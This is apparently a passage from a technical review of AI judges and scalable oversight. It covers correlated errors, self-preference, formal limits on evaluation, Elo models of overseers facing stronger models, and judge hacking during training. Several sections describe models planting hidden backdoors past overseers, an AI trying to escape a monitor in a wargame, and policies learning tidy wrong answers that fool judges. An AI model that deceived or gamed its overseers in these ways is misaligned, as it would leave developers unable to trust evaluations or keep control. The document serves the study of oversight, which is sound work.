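On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, which reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Filtering helped weak and middling policies most. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B could improve the results of strong policies much, so GPT-4o was little better as a judge of those policies.

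### Whether the results hold for newer models

Most of the models in this experiment were small, and none reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated parts of it with two Qwen3 judges, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, that did reason at length. These judges rejected more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, which the earlier judges had not done consistently. They still rejected fewer errors from stronger policies, though the decline seems to have been milder. The decline also appeared with a judge of 235 billion parameters and with two other judging prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first.

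These checks changed the judges but not the policies, which still answered without long reasoning. A policy that checks its own work at length may remove even more of its obvious errors before a judge sees them.

The closest evidence on frontier models comes from advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 proofs written by language models, then gave the same proofs to frontier models to judge. The table shows six of the eleven judges, with their own scores at proving undergraduate theorems.

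| Judge | Own proof score | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% |

The researchers chose proofs on which a smaller judge's repeated verdicts had varied, so these rates are probably lower than they would be on typical proofs. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs despite being the second-best prover. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly three-quarters of them, but a rejection for the wrong reason gives the reader little help, and its true negative rate fell to 55.1% when the researchers also required its explanation to match the experts'.

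Kong and colleagues compared each model's proofs of 31 doctoral-level problems with its verdicts on other proofs of the same statements. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This is more encouraging than the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems. But better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs. GPT-5.5 often treated a conventional omission or an unusual choice of notation as a serious error.

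The kinds of error also changed with ability. GPT-5.5's proofs failed most often because the model pursued the wrong goal or misread the problem (44%), and less often because of faulty reasoning (28%). For Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker model, the figures were 27% and 46%. This fits the claim that stronger models make less obvious errors, since a proof that correctly establishes the wrong thing contains no faulty step. However, about 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted when judging had faults in reasoning or structure, perhaps because such faults were more common in the test. The results also pool proofs from several models, so they can't show directly whether judges did worse on proofs from the stronger ones.

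Judges can find many of these errors. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed eight checks. On 94 new proofs, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 51.6% to 85.0%, and the share of valid proofs accepted also rose slightly. GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% of the invalid proofs in this set but accepted only 63.2% of the valid ones.

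Judges that check work by writing programs have the opposite weakness, which is that they reject too many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. A fluent explanation can't affect a program's result, but the program may test for too narrow a version of the right answer.

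### Errors that the judge and the policy share

A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

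similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that both models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is the agreement two unrelated models with the same accuracies would have if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

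For example, suppose two models each get 80% of ten-option questions right. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 0.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 64.4%. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong option on half of those. They are then both right on 70%, so they agree on 75%, and their similarity is 0.30.

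The researchers then had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

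Goel and colleagues also compared 130 open-weight models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on difficult questions, so they don't explain most of the trend. If the trend continues, judges and policies will share more blind spots as both improve. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, where two models can choose the same wrong option for different reasons.

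*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same trend in three collections of 20 to 349 models. When two models on one leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers then used some of the leading models' answers as answer keys for grading the rest. Each key overrated models weaker than the model that produced it, because it accepted the errors they shared. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that the model behind the key had missed. A judge that grades by its own answers would therefore mark a policy down for correctly answering questions the judge gets wrong.

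The wording of a task can mislead the judge and the policy in the same way. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, one problem was to prove a false statement. Some models invented algebraic facts to prove it, and nearly every frontier judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. In another problem, stronger models noticed that part of the statement was false and gave a counterexample. Judges took marks off because these models had not proved the statement as written.

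### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Some of it is justified, because a judge that writes better answers should choose them more often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore separates cases where the judge's own answer is worse from cases where it is better.

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's, and its own are better in 70 cases. It chooses its own answer in 63 of those cases and in 12 of the other 30. That makes 75 times, only five more than it should. But in 12 of those 75 cases its own answer was worse, and training on the judge's choices would reinforce those 12 answers.

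A model's preference for its own answers matters most for detecting errors when those answers are wrong, and there is some evidence that the preference is stronger then. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own answers than other models', and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong.

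Studies disagree about how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, while 9 were biased against them and 3 showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found a mixture of positive and negative bias in older models, and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour other models in their own families.

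Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. One judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, presumably because it marked every answer harshly, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers.

Self-preference also depends on the type of task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revisions whose correctness a program could check, and found little or no bias. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges seemed to favour models from their own family, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the type of error. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of favouritism in its frontier judges. The bias therefore seems most common where quality is a matter of opinion, though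 *Verification Mirage* is an exception. On tasks with definite answers, the larger problem may be that the judge lacks the same knowledge as the model it grades.

### Whether to use a judge from another model family

A judge from another developer should share fewer of the policy's errors, and experiments by Lu and colleagues support this. Their results also suggest that this advantage grows as models improve. Qwen models trained to reason accepted more of their own wrong answers than versions without that training, and gained less from checking themselves, but the training made them much better at checking answers from other model families. Better reasoning can therefore improve a judge, provided the policy is different enough from it.

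Models from different developers can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the models have no publicly known connection. Across the leaderboard that included both models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise of more than 5 points.

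The same problem affects current frontier judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for the difficulty of the pairs barely changed the correlation among frontier judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. These studies compared judges with one another, not with the policies they grade. Still, if three companies' models share a weakness as judges, they probably share some of it when they write answers.

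Using a judge from a different model family may also change the judge's strictness more than its ability to find errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) asked judges whether 300 solutions to science problems had reached the answer by a shortcut. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% of them, while Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% and mostly agreed with each other. The judges' remaining errors were mainly shortcuts they missed on problems too hard for them to solve.

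A judge's ability on the particular task can matter more than its general ability. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier model solved a programming task about time intervals in only one of three attempts. As judge, it praised answers that made the same mistake it had made about intervals that touch. A cheaper model solved the task in all three attempts and was not misled. The experiment covered only a few tasks, but the check is easy to repeat because it took only twelve calls to each judge and cost a few pence.

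Running the same judge again is a poor substitute for using one with different blind spots. Suppose a judge always accepts half of a policy's wrong answers and has a 30% chance of accepting each of the others on each check. One check lets through 65% of the wrong answers. If answers must pass five checks, just over 50% of the wrong ones still get through, and more checks can't bring this below half. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses such sequences of checks and concludes that developers should test a judge on the errors of the policy it will grade. Artificial errors or another model's mistakes may not include the ones the judge always accepts.

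## Formal models of a judge weaker than the model it grades

Two mathematical results concern judges weaker than the models they grade. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much a judge can help a developer measure a model's accuracy. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how often a weaker AI system succeeds in overseeing a stronger one that is trying to evade it. Neither result covers training a model on rewards from a weaker judge.

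### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers are right. Expert labels are expensive. A judge can grade many more answers for the same money, but the share it accepts may be far from the share that are right.

A weak judge can even rank models in the wrong order. For example, suppose a judge answers yes-no questions with 80% accuracy and accepts any answer that matches its own. Models A and B both correctly answer every question the judge gets right. Of the remaining questions, A gets a quarter right and B gets three quarters right, so their overall accuracies are 85% and 95%. Because the judge is wrong on those remaining questions, it accepts the models' wrong answers and rejects their right ones. It therefore accepts 95% of A's answers and only 85% of B's.

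Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes–no questions when every ranked model correctly answers every question the judge gets right. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly. When Llama 3 70B judged the ten best models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scrambled their order without fully reversing it. Llama itself answered 79% of the questions correctly, but a simulated judge with only 60% accuracy kept the order almost intact because its mistakes were random.

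A developer can correct for a judge's bias by having experts label a small random sample of answers that the judge has also graded:

estimate = judge's acceptance rate on many answers + (experts' acceptance rate − judge's acceptance rate on the labelled sample)

For example, suppose a judge accepts 88% of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, experts accept 160 answers (80%) and the judge accepts 172 (86%). The judge's acceptance rate seems to be 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 82%.

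This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average however biased the judge is. But the 6-point correction comes from only 200 labels, so it has sampling error that would not shrink even if the judge graded a million more answers. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the correct grades poorly. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the expert labels alone.

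### Why the judge saves at most half of the labels

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the benefit depends only on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

A factor of 1.8 means that 1,000 expert labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 1,800 expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples and no prior knowledge of the judge's errors. Their main theorem is that r² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The saving factor is therefore at most two, so the developer still needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge.

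To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model and a judge each get 900 of 1,000 yes–no questions right and are never wrong on the same one. The judge rejects 200 answers, of which 100 are the model's errors and 100 are right answers to questions the judge got wrong. It accepts 80% of answers, all of them right, while 90% of the model's answers are right. This gives:

r² = (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8)² / (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.44

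The saving factor is 1.8 when the judge's verdicts get half weight. No judge that is right 90% of the time could do better with this model, because this one already catches every error. But it makes as many mistakes as the model does, so half of its rejections are wrong, and experts need about as many labels to estimate its error rate as to estimate the model's. The judge therefore saves nothing if its verdicts get full weight. If the judge and the model were both right 99% of the time, the best possible factor would be 1.98.

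The factor is lower when the judge shares some of the model's errors, and Goel and colleagues found that similar models do share errors. In the table, the judge and the model each still get 900 questions right, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Model's errors that the judge shares | r² | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| 10 of 100 (independent errors) | 0.39 | 1.64 |
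| 50 of 100 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 100 of 100 | none | 1.00 |

In the last row the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts contain no information, although 90% of them are right. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a developer knows only that a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time on every model, two models are certain to be ranked correctly only if they differ by more than 30 points.

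The squared correlation also follows from the two rates in the first section. If J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, then:

r² = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J² / [acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate)]

This gives a saving factor of 1.75 for the weaker policy in the previous section's table, where the judge rejected 68% of wrong answers. For the stronger policy, the judge rejected 17% of wrong answers, and the factor is 1.03. The judge would be almost useless for measuring the stronger policy's accuracy, even though about 79% of its verdicts on that policy were right.

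Real judges in 2024 mostly stayed under the limit of two, even when they were somewhat better than the model they graded. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B give a probability for each answer instead of a verdict. This raised the factor, but it was still below two when Llama judged Claude 3.5, the stronger model.

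### Ways around the limit

The most direct way around the limit is a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to twenty. The limit in the theorem depends on how often the judge's verdicts are wrong compared with how often the model's answers are. So where checking is much easier than solving, a judge may be accurate enough even if it could not have produced the answers itself.

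A panel of judges could also be more accurate than the model if its members make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when the judges' errors are correlated. With three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 82% if the correlation is 0.5. For a model with 85% accuracy, only the independent panel would be more accurate than the model and so escape the limit of two.

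Another option is to use what the developer already knows about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. If both rates are known exactly, the model's accuracy follows from the acceptance rate:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The judge's true and false positive rates can change with the model it grades. Suppose a developer measures the judge on the weaker policy from the previous section and finds a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 32%. The judge accepts 92.6% of the stronger policy's answers. With the old rates, the formula gives that policy an accuracy of 96%, but its true accuracy is 80%. The estimate is too high because the judge's false positive rate on the stronger policy is 83%. Prior knowledge of the rates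 can therefore save many labels, but only if someone has checked that they still apply.

Correcting for a known bias without any labels has a similar problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a judge's preference for certain kinds of presentation, such as longer answers. The method helped when the true ranking did not share that preference. But on a set of machine-written summaries, human scores also rose with length, and the correction made it harder to identify the best summaries. The same happened on a set of chatbot answers, where the share of the two best answers it recovered fell from 58% to 52%. A developer needs some true labels to know whether the true ranking shares the judge's preference.

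Some models that need measuring are behind the frontier, and judges may save more human labels on those. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows which combinations of judge error rates and model accuracy let a corrected judge give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

### Why the theorem does not rule out training with a weaker judge

The theorem limits how precisely a developer can measure a model, but training requires rewards that favour right answers over wrong ones, not a precise measurement. The judge in the yes–no example accepts 89% of right answers and no wrong ones, so J is 0.89. The result of Rad and colleagues implies that this judge would be an excellent source of rewards if its errors were random, even though it can't save half of the labels needed for a measurement.

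The theorem affects how a developer monitors training. Because a judge's bias can differ from model to model, Dorner and colleagues note that the developer must estimate it separately for each one. A policy in training becomes a slightly different model with every update, so the developer needs true labels for its latest outputs to check whether the judge is still accurate. Once the policy is as accurate as the judge, the judge's verdicts can replace at most half of those labels.

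### Rating an overseer and the model it oversees

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. One rated 200 points higher wins 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

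These are task ratings, which apply to one game and one role, so each model has one rating as overseer and another as the overseen model. Each model also has a general rating, for which the researchers used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. They assume that a task rating depends on the general rating in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game and its task rating stays at a minimum. Above that level, the task rating rises in a straight line with the general rating. It stops rising when the model plays as well as the game allows.

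All three stages appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The researchers then had 13 or 14 models play each of four games that resemble oversight:

- In debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and a judge picks one.
- In Mafia, five villagers talk among themselves and try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In backdoor code, a model adds a hidden fault to a program. The program must still pass its tests and fail on one chosen input, and an overseer must not flag it.
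- In the wargame, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

The slope of each line shows how many task points a model gains per point of general ability. Oversight becomes easier as models improve if the overseer's line is steeper than its opponent's. The last column is the predicted success rate against a model 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of intermediate overseers.

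| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | positive | near zero | 51.7% |
| Mafia | positive, and steeper than its opponent's | positive | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | nearly flat | steep | 10.0% |
| Wargame | positive | near zero | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge that ignored the arguments and guessed would win 50% of the time. More encouragingly, more capable debaters did not make the judge's task harder, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent. (A later section covers debate as a way of training a critic.) The wargame has similar slopes but the lowest success rate, so favourable slopes don't help much if the overseer starts far behind.

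The backdoor result is probably too pessimistic. More capable models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. This improvement must stop once nearly every backdoor works, and the steep line should then flatten. The ordinary errors that Zhou and colleagues studied, unlike the deliberate faults in these short programs, were harder to detect when they came from stronger models. Engels and colleagues add that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

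### Chains of overseers

An overseer could start with a model only slightly stronger than itself instead of overseeing a much stronger one directly. If the oversight succeeds, that model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues assume that every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

For equal slopes of 1 and equally spaced steps, the overseen model's lead in task rating at each step is:

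lead = (general gap / number of steps) − overseer's head start

The head start is the overseer's advantage in task rating over an opponent of equal general ability. If the gap and the head start are both 400, the first overseer and the final model have the same task rating. With no head start, the final model is 400 task points ahead. The table shows how often a chain succeeds in each case.

| Steps | Each step, head start of 400 | Whole chain | Each step, no head start | Whole chain |
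|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

With the head start, two steps are better than one because each is much easier, but four are worse than two because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Without a head start, an overseer would win only half the time even against a model of equal ability, so every extra step makes the chain less likely to succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is then best for a gap of any size. Where the game strongly favours the overseer, they find that the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the gap.

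Chains slow the decline in success as the gap grows but don't prevent it. With the same head start of 400 and a gap of 800, one step succeeds 9% of the time and the best chain, which has four steps, succeeds 33% of the time. At a gap of 1,200, the success rate is 1% with one step and about 19% with six.

### How far the rating model can be trusted

The general ratings of the models in these games ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so every prediction for a gap of 400 extends the fitted lines beyond the data. An undiscovered plateau for either side could change the results a great deal.

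A single scale of ability also leaves out which errors two models share. It gives two judges with the same rating the same chance of success against a given model, even if one shares most of that model's blind spots and the other shares none. In the calculation for yes–no questions above, this difference alone moved the saving factor from 1.8 to 1. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability because it records which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the irregularities among weaker models.

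Multiplying the success rates assumes the steps are independent. If the same games were easy or hard for every overseer in the chain, successes would tend to occur together and the chain would do better than the table suggests. It could do worse if a model that passed the first step kept a subtle flaw that made it a worse overseer. In the two-step chain with a head start, the second step succeeds 76% of the time. If the flaw reduced this to less than 66%, one step would be the better choice.

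The formal model also assumes that an overseer makes its opponent trustworthy by winning one short game. In the experiments, losing a game did not change the overseen model or qualify it to serve as a trusted overseer. Real oversight would also have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which a failure at any time means permanent loss of control. If oversight had a 99% chance of succeeding each month, the chance of having avoided failure would fall to one half after 69 months.

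Some papers from 2026 address questions that the rating model leaves open. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) uses negotiations between models of unequal ability to study whether stronger models exploit the limits of weaker supervisors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers formal guarantees for AI agents that act in a series of steps. Its method builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that use past cases to set a limit on the error rate, whereas the rating model predicts success from a gap in ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker judge give more accurate reward labels to a stronger model's answers, which bears more directly on training.

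The most serious omission for AI judges is that the researchers told the models in these games to defeat the overseer but did not train them to do so. Training against one judge could raise a model's rating against that judge without changing the model's general ability. The gap in general ability between model and judge would then be a poor guide to how long the judge remains useful. Experiments with fixed judges can test this possibility directly.

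## What happens to a fixed judge when a policy is trained against it

A fixed judge does not change during training, so any change in its accuracy must come from the policy. In experiments with fixed judges, researchers track the judge's reward and a measure of true quality that is not used in training. They have often seen the reward rise while the measure of true quality does not, which is the sign of judge hacking. They agree less about which judges resist it longest.

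### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then optimised a policy against each of them.

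As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising. The true score rose too at first, then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the true score with one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the reward model picks its favourite:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

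Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original policy. The number α sets how much the policy gains early on, and β sets how soon the gains turn into losses. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. Under reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to its starting value when d is 7.4. If β is 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5.

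In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every reward model, while β shrank as the reward model grew. So a larger reward model let the policy train for longer before the true score fell, but did not make early training more effective. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped. A penalty for moving away from the original policy in effect only stopped training earlier, and did not improve the best true score at a given distance.

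Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, so the curves might not hold for stronger models.

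### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Against a judge with no reference answer, a policy may gain nothing before the hacking begins. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school maths by self-play, in which a model learns from its own verdicts. Each of two rounds had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model accepts or rejects each answer without a reference.
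3. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Zhou had the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of errors for the judge to catch. A program compared the final answers with an answer key, but Zhou did not use the results in training.

On 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge and the policy were the same model, so training could have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The 8-billion-parameter judge accepted the smallest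 share of wrong answers from before training and the largest share from after it. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy and somewhat shorter than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

A control experiment kept the same training method but took the rewards from the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. When the judge supplied the rewards, its acceptance rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not improve. The judge's verdicts, not the training method, therefore caused the inflation.

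The policy had learned more than the quirks of one model. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to other judges not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted and its Youden's J.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | J, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
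| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge lost more than half of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Using the panel of three judges as the reward made the problem worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three at once, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that was not on the panel, Qwen3-14B, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

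A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 21% accuracy the largest possible gap is 79 points, and self-play produced a gap of 74. When the models could reason before answering, they started at 76–88% accuracy and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. In one of these tests the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, so the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept, not because the judge had become reliable.

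Hacking also depended partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B in five runs that differed only in random seed, three showed clear inflation and two showed none.

### When the judge writes its own answer first

Zhou removed most of the problem by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the hacked wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain. The policy's solution was visible both times. The judge evidently could catch these errors, but without the requirement it usually followed the solution in front of it instead of working the problem out.

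If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the test questions on its own, so the limit was about 7%. Zhou also used this kind of judge to supply the rewards, hiding the policy's solution from it. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and there was no inflation, but accuracy did not improve.

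The result depends on the judge having an unusually large advantage over the policy. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which had to answer without much reasoning, solved 21%. A judge working near the limit of its own ability doesn't have this advantage. In a separate test on programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how much more often they approved their choice than it actually worked. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, this overestimate fell from 38 percentage points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which mostly wrote wrong solutions, it grew from 59 points to 64. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which an essay doesn't have.

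### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

How fast and how far a policy hacks its judge may depend on the judge's own ability or on the capability gap between judge and policy. The rating model of Engels and colleagues would suggest the gap. Most experiments can't separate the two explanations, because improving the judge while keeping the policy the same also changes the gap in the judge's favor. For example, Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy made hacking faster, which fits both explanations.

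In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang tried to separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the policy, using a crossed design in which judges of different strength grade two policies. Such a design can compare a mediocre judge far ahead of a very weak policy with a good judge only slightly ahead of a better one. The mediocre judge should resist hacking longer if the size of the lead is what matters, and the good judge should if ability is.

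The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which at first solved 33% and 61% of new school maths problems. The judges saw each problem and solution without a reference and answered yes or no without reasoning. Wang measured their ability before training by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The capability gap compares this with the policy's accuracy:

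gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

For hacking, Wang measured how much of the judge's initial ability to reject wrong answers had disappeared:

depth = (false positive rate now − false positive rate at the start) / (1 − false positive rate at the start)

For example, a judge that accepts 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later has lost 31 of a possible 84 points, which is a depth of 0.37. The onset is the training step at which depth first reaches 0.3 and stays there for a second measurement. The table lists all 12 pairings, with the most accurate judges first, and gives depth as the average over steps 101 to 150.

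| Judge | Policy | Judge's size relative to policy | AUC | Onset (step) | Depth | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
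| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 3.0 | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.4 | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
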